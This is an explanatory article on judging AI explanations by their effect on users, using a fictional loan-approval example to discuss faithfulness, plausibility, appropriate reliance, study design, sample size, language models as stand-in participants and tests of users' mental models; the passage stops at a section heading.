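# Judging AI explanations by their effect on users: understanding, appropriate reliance and mental effort

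## What it means to judge an explanation by its effect on people

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to their users. An explanation here is information a user receives about how or why a system produced an output, or about whether to believe that output. Researchers can judge an explanation in two ways. They can calculate one of its properties, such as its length or how closely it matches the workings of the system. Or they can test whether it helps users understand the system better, accept its good outputs and reject its bad ones, all without too much mental effort.

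### A loan officer and a forecast

A loan officer at a bank, for example, might review an application to borrow $20,000 over five years. The applicant earns $48,000 a year, missed two card payments in the past twelve months, started a new job eight months ago and has some savings. An AI system estimates from the file that the chance of default is 64 percent. It labels any application above 50 percent "default". The officer sees the label and an explanation, then makes the final decision.

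The applicant is fictional, but the setting is a common one in experiments. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, chose loan approval because following the AI's advice carries a clear risk and a clear benefit, and because most laypeople know enough about loans to decide. The explanation could take any of these forms:

| Form | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
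| Feature attribution | Average applicant: 20 points. Missed payments: +25. Loan size against income: +14. Short time in job: +10. Savings: −5. Total: 64. |
| Rule | Two or more missed payments in a year, and a loan above 40 percent of yearly income: forecast default. |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier borrowers with nearly the same file, two of whom defaulted. |
| Counterfactual | With a loan of $12,000, the forecast would have been repayment. |
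| Written reasons | A short paragraph arguing that recent missed payments and a new job make a large loan risky. |
| Reasoning trace | Several hundred words, generated before the forecast, that go through the file item by item. |

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. A rule is a small model that the officer can apply to the next file to get a forecast. Past cases let the officer compare the current file with earlier ones, and a counterfactual describes a small change that would have flipped the result. In each case, a procedure extracts the explanation from the forecasting model or its data.

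*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a language model makes a forecast and then justifies it in writing, it generates the justification by the same process as the forecast, with no access to information about how the forecast came about. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, but that alone does not show that the answer depended on it.

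### What a computer can calculate and what it cannot

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys the mathematical formulas that researchers use to score explanations. It calls a property computational if such a formula can describe it, and finds that nearly all computational properties fall into four groups. Robustness is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation captures the process that produced the output. Complexity is the effort needed to understand the explanation, which the formulas approximate by its size. Homogeneity is whether the explanation is equally good for different groups of people, such as younger and older applicants.

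Faithfulness matters most for what follows. To measure it for the rule in the table, we compare the AI's forecast for application x, f(x), with the rule's forecast, E(x). We run both on a thousand old applications, score each disagreement as 1 and each agreement as 0, and take the average. If they disagree on 100 applications, the rule's unfaithfulness is 0.1. The calculation doesn't include whether those thousand people repaid their loans, so a rule that perfectly matches a bad model rightly gets an unfaithfulness of 0.

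An attribution doesn't produce a forecast, so researchers test it by changing the input. One test resets the features rated important to a neutral baseline value, giving an altered file x′, and measures |f(x) − f(x′)|. If missed payments account for 25 points, changing two missed payments to none should lower the forecast from 64 to about 39. If the forecast barely changes, the explanation has named a feature that did not matter. A second test keeps the top features and resets all the others. A large change then means the explanation left out something important. Subhash and colleagues warn that the choice of baseline strongly affects the results of both tests.

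Herrewijnen and colleagues explain why these tests are poorly suited to language models. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change the output. A model may also ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, so its answer stays the same even when every word it cited is deleted. An unchanged answer can count as evidence that the stated reasons were unfaithful, but a changed answer proves little, because removing a comma could have changed it too.

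Subhash and colleagues contrast the computational properties with a second group, which they call human-centric: semantic alignment between the explanation and the user's mental model (also called understandability), whether the explanation encourages appropriate reliance, whether it encourages engagement and learning, and how much mental effort it takes to follow. A mental model is the user's working picture of what the system does, what it relies on and where it fails. An attribution to "missed payments" fits the officer's picture, but one to "latent factor 3" does not, even if it is faithful. These properties are all intermediate quantities between the explanation and what the bank cares about, which is how well the officer decides.

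Appropriate reliance, accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, is an older concern than explainable AI. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed decades of work on people and automatic machinery. They describe pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. They also describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned, leaving the ship to drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. The literature called these failures misuse and disuse; for AI advice, the usual terms are overreliance and underreliance. Lee and See recommended trust that matches what the machine can do, rather than simply more trust. They also distinguished trust, an attitude,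 from reliance, a behaviour. An officer may trust the forecast and still ignore it because she has no time to open the screen, so asking her about trust does not establish how she uses the system.

Subhash and colleagues claim that only user studies can truly measure the human-centric properties. Each of these properties is a relation between an explanation and a person, and a formula takes only the explanation into account. The same six lines of attribution may suit an officer with twenty years' experience and baffle a trainee. But proxies exist, and Subhash and colleagues accept that parts of these properties can be made computational. For example, one can count units of information and use the count as a stand-in for whether readers feel overwhelmed. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) draws much the same line between the two groups and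 adds that it "is not binary".

Most later work on when a formula can stand in for a user study builds on *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which distinguishes three levels of evaluation. In the most demanding, real users do the real task, such as loan officers deciding loan applications. In the second, ordinary people do a simplified task, such as using an explanation to predict the AI's output. The third involves no people and scores the explanation by formula. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this last level most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or explanation in question. A formula can therefore replace later user studies, but its use must be justified by an earlier one, and a measure validated on students may not hold for loan officers. There is little evidence of this kind. *Towards a Comprehensive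 Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) notes how little is known about whether the measurable properties make explanations appropriate in real settings.

Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They could confirm a test with people in only 128 of them, or 0.7 percent. That figure is almost certainly too low, because their search kept only papers whose title or abstract had a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so the search would have missed a paper that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their figure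 could be off by a factor of ten, which would still give only 7 percent. They also cite *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, in which Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed about 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five included an evaluation with real users. Even by that estimate, most explanation methods are published without anyone having tested how they affect people.

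### Why plausibility and convincingness do not count

Two popular criteria appear on neither list. One is plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how convincing an explanation is to humans. They contrast it with faithfulness and warn that confusing the two is dangerous. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, report that 68 of 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation used plausibility, more than any other criterion. The usual method is to have people mark the features they consider important and then measure the overlap with the features in the explanation. The bank could do this by asking senior officers to underline the decisive items in each file, but the calculation would not involve the forecasting model.

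Subhash and colleagues argue that plausibility is not a property of explanations, by which they mean something that helps predict how well people will do with them. They reason that when an explanation is implausible, either the explanation method or the model is at fault. If the method is at fault, the explanation is unfaithful, which the property of faithfulness already covers. If the model is at fault, the explanation has served its purpose by exposing the problem. They dismiss convincingness more briefly, on the grounds that an explanation is meant to inform the user about the model and that persuasion is a separate task.

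The loan case illustrates this. Suppose most Monday applications in the bank's old data came from a branch whose customers were in financial trouble, so the model learned to raise its forecast for every Monday application. A faithful attribution would then include "submitted on a Monday: +20", which the officer would rightly find absurd. A rival method, tuned to match what senior officers underline, lists missed payments and income for the same forecast. The officer accepts this explanation and refuses the loan. The rival's explanation is more plausible, but it hides the model's defect. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong decision a misleading explanation. They cite an experiment in which explanations of this kind raised 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

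The argument has a gap, because an explanation can also look implausible when the reader lacks relevant knowledge. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that a model's true mechanism need not match what people already know. If the hour at which people apply does predict default, a faithful explanation will mention it, and an officer who has never heard of such a pattern may reject a good forecast. Readers who lack knowledge can also be convinced by a flawed explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which a layperson finds convincing but a doctor recognises as flawed. The reader's lack of knowledge is therefore a third source of implausibility, which makes a plausibility score even harder to interpret. It also means that users who are shown an odd-looking feature may not draw the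 right conclusion from it.

Some researchers would keep plausibility as a criterion. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats it as a prerequisite for intelligibility because people need it to make sense of things, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025) retains it because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. But the officer objects to the Monday attribution precisely because she understands it perfectly, so an explanation can be intelligible without being plausible. *Unifying VXAI* is probably right that plausibility helps people accept explanations, but acceptance is only desirable when the forecast is correct.

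*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) proposes, on more practical grounds, that users may gain more from explanations that are plausible in their context than from ones that correspond exactly to the algorithm. In the interviews it draws on, users found technically correct explanations unintelligible and asked for concrete examples tied to the care setting they worked in. This looks more like a demand for semantic alignment than for plausibility, since an explanation can use the reader's own terms and still report something the reader does not expect. One of the experts interviewed also warned that a false explanation may do more harm in critical medical uses. The distinction between semantic alignment and plausibility is not entirely clear, because a mental model includes beliefs about what the system relies on as well as a vocabulary. Liao and colleagues handle this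 by using separate criteria for whether an explanation is easy to understand and whether it agrees with what the user already knows.

Plausibility can help users spot wrong decisions, but it should not be a score to maximise. The officer caught the Monday defect by noticing that the explanation made no sense. Jin and colleagues argue that researchers should optimise for the correlation between plausibility and correctness, so that explanations seem plausible when the decision is right and implausible when it is wrong. Persuasion can have a role too. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, accepts it as a goal of explanation, provided users are persuaded because they understand how the system works and what mistakes it can make.

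Language models raise some doubt about whether faithfulness is what counts in an explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest reading a model's written reasons as arguments for a person to evaluate, without assuming that they describe how the model reached its answer. Yet they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with that suggestion. Whether faithfulness matters seems to depend on what the explanation is for. If the written reasons cite two missed payments, the loan officer can check the file, and if the file confirms them, they count against the applicant whether or not they influenced the model. A checkable argument may be enough for deciding this one loan, but it is useless for finding out that the model penalises Mondays.

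### How the three properties come apart

Understanding, appropriate reliance and mental effort need not rise and fall together. A two-sentence justification in plain banking language takes seconds to read and matches how a loan officer thinks, but if the forecast is wrong, it may lead her to the wrong decision. Reading twelve complete files of past borrowers might teach her that the system misjudges seasonal workers and improve her decisions for months, but it would take twenty tiring minutes per application.

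Experiments on loan decisions have found gaps of both kinds. In one experiment by He and colleagues, 306 people judged loan applications, first alone and then with the AI's advice and explanations. Some got the explanations on a dashboard, others through a chat interface. Chat users had somewhat better understanding and more trust. Users of both interfaces still relied on the AI when they should not have, and a version of the chat that ran on a language model made this worse. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have explored an explanation believe they understand more than they do.

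Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, gave 288 people eight loan requests each, with no AI, with AI advice alone, or with advice and one of four kinds of explanation. Participants found counterfactuals less understandable, yet counterfactuals raised overall accuracy. When the AI was right, they also increased reliance on it and lowered mental effort. A bank that asked its officers only which explanation was clearest might have discarded the one that helped most. But counterfactuals could also increase reliance on correct advice by making people readier to agree with the AI, and only the cases where the AI was wrong can show whether people were judging the advice better or just agreeing more.

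## Designing a study that separates helpful explanations from persuasive ones

Suppose that without explanations, the bank's loan officers accept 80 percent of the AI's correct forecasts and 50 percent of its wrong ones. With explanation A, they accept 90 percent of the correct forecasts and 60 percent of the wrong ones; with explanation B, they accept 85 and 40 percent. Explanation A makes the officers more likely to accept any forecast, right or wrong, while B helps them tell correct forecasts from wrong ones. If the AI is right four times out of five, and an officer who rejects a forecast makes the opposite decision, both explanations raise the share of correct decisions from 74 to 80 percent, so the difference between them would not show in a study that reported only this share.

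### The purpose of the explanation

Designing the study starts with the explanation's purpose, which determines whether persuasion counts as success. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) define a measure for each of five purposes. When engineers use explanations to improve a model, the measure is how good the model is afterwards. When people use explanations to learn a subject, the measure is their score on a later test. When a person makes a decision with an AI's advice, the measure is how well the two perform together. When explanations tell rejected loan applicants what to change, the measure is the benefit of the change, counted only if they make it. For a film recommender, the measure can be how often viewers follow the suggestions.

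Explanation A would score higher than B on the film recommender's measure. Persuasion also matters for rejected applicants, because good advice doesn't help those who ignore it. But agreement has no value in itself for the loan officer.

Explanations for an auditor looking for unfair treatment need different measures. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a seminar about evaluation, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) consider reliance irrelevant to audits. They would measure whether the auditor understands the system, and whether the explanations are faithful and cover enough cases. A study of whether explanations expose the bank's Monday defect should therefore ask participants to find defects, and might not need them to decide any loan applications.

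### The users

Loan officers are hard to recruit in large numbers, so researchers often turn to crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. This works if they know roughly what the real users know. Stumpf and colleagues think that crowd workers could play job applicants in a study of a hiring system, but would find it harder to play hiring managers. For a study of which patient should get an intensive care bed, Stumpf and colleagues would recruit nurses.

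People who know too little about a task cannot use an explanation to catch mistakes. In *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022), participants judged whether a system had classified images of digits correctly. When the digits were in Kannada, an Indian script they did not know, they had some difficulty recognising correct classifications and major difficulty spotting wrong ones. A study with such participants would find a lot of overreliance, but most of it might disappear with real users. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) excluded 18 studies because their participants lacked relevant knowledge.

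Some researchers deliberately design tasks where prior knowledge can't help. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) asked people to check treatments for aliens, with invented drug names, so that medical knowledge could not affect their answers. This works well for testing whether people can follow an explanation, but poorly for studying overreliance, because real users reject bad advice partly by drawing on what they already know.

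Users also differ in what they want from a system. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 user studies and derives separate design goals for two groups. The goals are responsible use, acceptance and usability for people with little experience of AI, and performance for those who use AI professionally to analyse data or make decisions. Acceptance is a risky goal for novices because an explanation that led them to accept every output would meet it.

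### The task

The explanation must be able to change the decision. It can't if the loan officer can already judge every file correctly alone and so has no reason to read it, or knows nothing about lending and so can't use it. The most informative tasks are those where people need the AI's help but can recognise at least some of its mistakes when they see the right information.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, recommend a check before the study begins. Researchers simulate an ideal decision-maker who makes perfect use of all the information, and compare its scores with and without the information under test. If the scores barely differ, the study cannot show how well people use that information. The check is less decisive for explanations than for advice, because an attribution that repeats items from the loan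 file may still help a tired reader even though it adds little for an ideal decision-maker.

The researchers also need to know the right answer. This is difficult for loans because, as Stumpf and colleagues point out, nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The files must therefore come from loans that the bank granted, which excludes applicants whom earlier officers considered too risky.

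A proxy task, usually predicting what the AI will decide, is easier to run than a study of the real decision. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave an early warning against such tasks in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They showed people 24 photographs of meals, with a simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time. In the proxy experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content of each meal and predicted whether the AI would put fat above a certain share of the nutrients. In the other experiment, 102 people answered the fat question themselves, and 65 of them saw both the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Half of the explanations showed four meals that the AI had classed as similar, and the rest listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

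| Result | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: people who preferred this type | 62% | 38% |
| Real decision: people who preferred this type | 37% | 63% |
| Real decision: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decision: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The proxy task showed no difference in performance between the two kinds of explanation, and people preferred the example pictures to the ingredient lists. In the real task, they preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but caught fewer of the AI's errors with them. In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. A person who cannot estimate fat content can still spot that mistake by comparing the churros with pictures of four plates of fries.

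Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the difference. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but they can answer the question about fat by copying the AI's recommendation. The ingredient lists took more thought, so people making real decisions may have skipped them and followed the AI.

In a small third study, eleven people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Talking had apparently made them think harder about the explanations, so thinking aloud is a poor way to measure how often people accept an output, though it can show why they do.

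### Ratings and behaviour

Buçinca and colleagues' 2020 experiments tested only two explanation types on one kind of decision, but later work supports their warning about ratings. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations improved people's own sense of understanding, while the effects on tested understanding were mixed. Cau and Spano's 2025 loan experiment found a similar gap: people rated counterfactuals as less understandable but decided more accurately with them. These results provide little evidence about proxy tasks. The evidence for that comes mainly from Buçinca and colleagues' own experiments, which they repeated with the same main results.

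Ratings can also depend on whether the output was right. In *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts*, people rated the helpfulness of explanations at 4.77 on average when the system classified a familiar digit correctly, and 3.49 when it misclassified one. They may have found the explanations helpful simply because they could see that the answer was correct. An average rating for the whole system would partly reflect its accuracy.

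Researchers still need ratings, because behaviour in a study does not show whether people would choose to use the explanation at work. An officer who finds it irritating may stop opening it, even if it helped her in the study. Stumpf and colleagues recommend comparing people's own ratings of their understanding with their scores on a comprehension test, since overconfidence could lead them to use the system too much. It seems safest to ask for ratings after a block of cases, because asking about understanding after every case could draw attention to the explanation, as thinking aloud can.

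### The comparison conditions

The comparison needs at least one group that sees the AI's output without an explanation. In Buçinca and colleagues' real task, people without AI answered 46 percent of the questions correctly, people with recommendations alone 68 percent, and people with both recommendations and explanations 74 percent. Comparing only the group without AI to the group with explanations would have shown a gain of 28 points, but 22 of those came from the recommendations. The group without AI is still useful because it shows whether people needed help.

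When a language model writes the explanation, the study could add a group that reads a paragraph of the same length and tone that only restates the file. If officers accept more forecasts after reading this paragraph, fluent text alone has persuaded them.

Researchers can assign each person to one condition (a between-subjects design) or show everyone several conditions in turn (a within-subjects design). A within-subjects design needs fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison, and it lets participants say which explanation they prefer. But people carry what they learn in one condition into the next. An officer who discovers from past cases that the system misjudges seasonal workers will remember this when she moves on to attributions. Varying the order spreads this effect evenly over the conditions but doesn't remove it. Stumpf and colleagues used a between-subjects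 design for their intensive care study. One group saw only the AI's recommendation, and two other groups also saw explanations, which differed between the groups.

A third design choice is when people see each piece of information. In a staged reveal, the officer first decides alone, then sees the forecast and decides again, then sees the explanation and decides a third time. If she switches from "repay" to "default" after the forecast and back to "repay" after the explanation, the researchers can see how each one changed her decision. Her first decision also helps them distinguish reliance from coincidence, because an officer who already thought the applicant would default has not relied on the AI when she agrees with it.

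However, answering alone first changes how people decide. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. If the bank's software shows the file, the forecast and the explanation together, a staged study will probably make the bank's officers look more careful than they are. People may also stick to an answer once they have given it. Stumpf and colleagues' nurses would first choose a patient alone and then see the recommendation, with or without an explanation depending on their group. Because every group takes the same first step, that step cannot explain a difference between them, but overreliance may be lower in all groups than it would be on a ward.

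The study design should match how people will use the system. If the bank plans to show everything at once, the main comparison should too. A smaller staged study can help explain the result.

### How often the system is wrong

Overreliance is hard to measure when the system is almost always right. If the bank's system were wrong in 2 percent of cases, about two out of three officers who judged 20 files would see no errors. Two hundred officers would make about 80 decisions on wrong forecasts, too few for a reliable comparison. Overall accuracy would not reveal overreliance either, because officers who accepted every forecast would score 98 percent.

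The error rate also affects which explanation appears better. The calculation below uses the acceptance rates for explanations A and B from the start of this section.

| Share of forecasts that are wrong | Correct decisions with A | Correct decisions with B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 85% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 70% | 75% |

When errors are rare, the persuasive explanation leads to more correct decisions, because most of the forecasts it persuades people to accept are correct. A bank that cared only about the number of correct decisions might reasonably choose it. But if a wrong loan can cost far more than a wrong refusal, counting correct decisions understates how much the rare errors matter.

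Most experiments therefore make errors more common. Buçinca and colleagues used an error rate of 25 percent. Stumpf and colleagues suggest 20 percent for the intensive care study and three errors in 20 images for a study in which medical experts correct a model, because participants who see too many mistakes lose trust in the system.

Including many errors in a study can change how officers behave, because people look harder for things that occur often. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied the share of targets among the items people labelled. As targets became more common, people missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms. In one of the experiments, people missed more than half of the targets when one item in ten was a target. The experiment didn't involve explanations, but officers searching for wrong forecasts face a similar task.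 If they respond the same way, a study with many errors would understate how often they accept wrong forecasts at work and overstate how often they reject correct ones. Researchers can recalculate total accuracy for the real error rate, as in the table, but the acceptance rates they use may be inaccurate.

The choice of errors matters too. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two experiments in which people thought a system less accurate after it failed on an easy task than after it failed on a hard one. An invented blunder may therefore make people warier than the system's usual mistakes would. Sampling errors at random from the real system avoids this and keeps each error with the explanation users would see. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded another 19 studies because a person or a script had simulated the AI.

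Participants also need to know something about the system's accuracy. Stumpf and colleagues propose telling them that it is well trained but can make mistakes. They are unsure whether to also state its true accuracy or a fixed figure such as 95 percent. Stating the true accuracy for the cases in the study seems better. If it is lower than 95 percent, participants who were given the fixed figure would have good reason to accept forecasts they might otherwise question, and researchers would count this as overreliance.

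### Incentives and instructions

Crowd workers face no consequences for approving a bad loan, and they can finish fastest by agreeing with the AI every time, so a study that pays a flat rate may measure impatience. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies of people deciding with AI. Of these, 52 paid bonuses, usually for accuracy, and only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results. The evidence on the effect of incentives is mixed. One study found that rewards affected overreliance, while another found that the amount at stake, within a small range, did not affect laypeople's trust in a model.

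A bonus for accuracy may also be too small to motivate checking. If a study pays 5 cents for each correct answer on 20 cases, and the system is right 80 percent of the time, a participant who always agrees with it earns 80 cents. One who catches all four errors and makes no mistakes earns a dollar, but has to examine every case for the extra 20 cents. Some studies also penalize errors, including one that paid 5 cents for a correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one.

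Payments also determine which decision is right. Suppose a study pays people as if a defaulted loan cost the bank three times what a repaid loan earns. A participant should then approve a loan only if the chance of default is below 25 percent. If the system estimates a 40 percent chance, it will label the application "repay" because its threshold is 50 percent, but a sensible participant will still refuse the loan. If the applicant did repay, an analysis that only checks whether people followed correct labels would record the refusal as underreliance. Hullman and colleagues therefore say that researchers should normally pay and judge participants by the same scoring rule, and explain it to them beforehand.

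Hullman and colleagues also want participants to have enough information to work out the best decision in principle. In their imaginary study, people decide whether to book flights, with an AI that predicts delays. Participants know that the AI is 80 percent accurate and see its confidence, but nobody tells them how often flights are late or whether the confidence figure takes the predicted answer into account. Those who see explanations follow wrong advice more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance. Hullman and colleagues object that even a perfectly rational participant could not have known when to follow the advice. Of 39 real studies that reported flaws in people's decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

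This objection is strongest against the claim that people decided badly. If the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the explanations still caused the difference between the groups, but it is unclear whether that difference reflects bad decisions. Following a forecast that has a 90 percent chance of being right is usually sensible, even when it turns out to be wrong.

### The number of participants

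The scarce resource in a study of overreliance is the error trial, one person's decision on one wrong output. Suppose the bank wants to know whether an explanation lowers overreliance from 50 to 40 percent. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting such a fall if it is real (this chance is the study's power), using the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. If all trials are independent, the number of error trials for each condition is

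n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384.

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. The formula squares the difference between the two rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Detecting a fall from 50 to 45 percent would take about 1,560 trials.

But trials by the same person are not independent, because someone who accepts one wrong forecast is more likely to accept the next. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity, from 0 if a person's answers are unrelated to 1 if they are all the same. With m error trials per person and a correlation of ρ, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many error trials as it would if they were independent. If each person judges 20 applications and the system is wrong on four, a correlation of 0.1 gives a factor of 1.3. The bank then needs about 500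 error trials, or 125 people, per condition.

Three conditions would take 375 people, plus a few more to replace those who fail attention checks. Buçinca and colleagues excluded between 8 and 10 percent of their participants for failing them. If the correlation were 0.3, the bank would need about 183 people per condition, so the correlation is worth estimating in a pilot study. Adding more errors per person has diminishing returns. Eight errors instead of four would reduce the number of people per condition from 125 to about 82, but would make the error rate less realistic.

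Ignoring the correlation between answers from the same person makes weak evidence look strong. Buçinca and colleagues reported that explanations raised accuracy from 68 to 74 percent, with a p-value of 0.02. The comparison involved 84 people, only 19 of whom saw recommendations without explanations, and the test appears to have treated their 2,016 answers as independent. If the correlation were just 0.1, the difference would no longer be significant. Their result on wrong recommendations is more secure, because that test compared each person's answers under the two types of explanation.

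### Language models as participants

Recruiting hundreds of people is expensive, so Kenny and colleagues tested whether AI models could replace them. They adapted five earlier studies, one for each of their five purposes, and gave them to 14 multimodal models, which can process images as well as text. They expected the models only to rank the explanations in the same order as people did, not to match people's exact scores.

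| Purpose | What people did | How well the models matched |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Learned most from counterfactuals, then causal explanations, then plain examples | 8 of 14 had the same order |
| Reliance | Predicted incomes best with similar cases, then with no AI, then with feature attributions | 4 of 14 had the same order |
| Model improvement | Improved a model most with information on both data and model, then data only, then model only | 6 of 14 had the same order; 2 were closer to the reverse |
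| Engagement | Rated their interest in a film after one of five explanations, or none | No exact match, but correlations of 0.41 to 0.90 |
| Advice to rejected applicants | Were less willing to follow plans that required larger changes | All 14 showed this tendency, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.76 |

The correlations compare rankings, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. All 14 models had a positive correlation for reliance, but this is less impressive than it sounds because three conditions have only six possible orders, and half of those correlate positively with the human order. Four of the 14 models matched the human order exactly, which is not far above the one in six expected from random guessing.

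The reliance result has other weaknesses. The control condition had no AI advice, so the comparison combines the effect of the explanation with that of the advice. The study measured total accuracy, which cannot distinguish explanation A from explanation B. Kenny and colleagues also ran a second reliance task, in which the models identified people's professions from short biographies. The models did so well without help that explanations could improve their performance only a little, and the main results omit this task.

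Kenny and colleagues explain that a model should still rank explanations correctly when its scores are wrong, as long as they are wrong by similar amounts. Suppose people score 63 percent with one explanation and 48 percent with another. A model that overestimates the first score by 20 points and the second by 10 still gets the order right, but one that overestimates the first by 5 and the second by 25 reverses it. Across 26 comparisons, models agreed with people more often when the difference between people's scores was large. Models are therefore least dependable when the scores are close, which is when a bank would most need a study.

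Taking more samples from a model can stabilize its ranking, but that ranking can still differ from the human one. About 100 samples were enough to recover 93 percent of the pairwise orderings obtained from the same model's full data.

Reliance is also likely to be particularly hard to simulate, because people often accept wrong advice to avoid the effort of checking it. The prompts for the reliance task told the models to set out their reasoning step by step, which resembles the thinking aloud that seems to have changed people's behaviour in Buçinca and colleagues' study. A model that works through every explanation is a poor stand-in for an officer who skips it. Kenny and colleagues recommend using models alongside human studies, for instance to choose which explanations to test on people. For reliance, even a shortlist chosen this way could leave out the explanation that would have helped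 the officers most.

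## Testing whether users understand the system

Researchers can test whether a loan officer understands the AI system by asking her to describe how it works or to predict what it will do. A description shows what she believes and why, but takes a long time to analyse. Predictions are quick to score, but she may get them right by luck or because she knows a lot about lending.

### Eliciting and scoring a mental model

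*Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a guide to evaluation methods, lists eleven ways to draw out a person's mental model. At the bank, five of them would look like this:

| Method | What the officer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Voices her thoughts while she works through applications with the AI | Recordings take a long time to transcribe and analyse |
| Structured questions | Answers prepared questions, such as when the system might be wrong | The result depends on the interviewer's skill |
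| Diagram | Draws the factors the system uses and labels the links between them | Drawing takes time |
| Prediction | Predicts the forecast for new files, rates her confidence and gives her reasons | Researchers must analyse the reasons and justify their choice of files |
| Comparison with an expert | Lists what is right and wrong with an explanation, then compares her list with an expert's | May reveal only part of the mental model |

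Researchers score a description by breaking it into simple statements and comparing them with an expert's. Suppose the expert's account of the loan system contains six statements: missed payments raise the forecast, a large loan relative to income raises it, a short time in the job raises it, savings lower it, applying on a Monday raises it, and the system labels any forecast above 50 percent "default". The officer makes five statements. Four match the expert's, and the fifth, that the system considers the applicant's neighbourhood, is false.

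She has covered 4 of the expert's 6 statements, or 67 percent, which the guide treats as a sign of how complete her mental model is. This figure doesn't account for false beliefs, so it makes sense to also report the share of her own statements that are true, here 4 of 5, or 80 percent. Both figures give every statement equal weight, although an officer who doesn't know about the Monday defect is worse off than one who forgot about savings.

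Kulesza and colleagues (2013) applied a similar distinction to explanations. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers the whole system. According to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), Kulesza and colleagues showed people different visualizations of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and asked them questions as they thought aloud. The researchers found that completeness improved people's mental models more than soundness did. An explanation that lists only the two largest factors can therefore be true and still leave the officer with a poor picture of the system.

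Different methods of testing understanding can give different results for the same person. *Measures for explainable AI* cites a study in which people who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions, and another in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. The guide recommends using more than one method, and suggests 10 to 12 representative participants as a reasonable number. If participants with better mental models also perform better, later studies can measure performance alone. Describing a system also teaches people about it, so researchers who want to study participants' usual decisions should observe those decisions before asking for descriptions.

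Comparing a user's account of the system with an expert's only works if the expert's is accurate. An engineer can accurately describe a short rule, but nobody can list everything that a large neural network relies on. Prediction tests avoid this problem because they check users' predictions against the system's actual output.

### Felt and tested understanding

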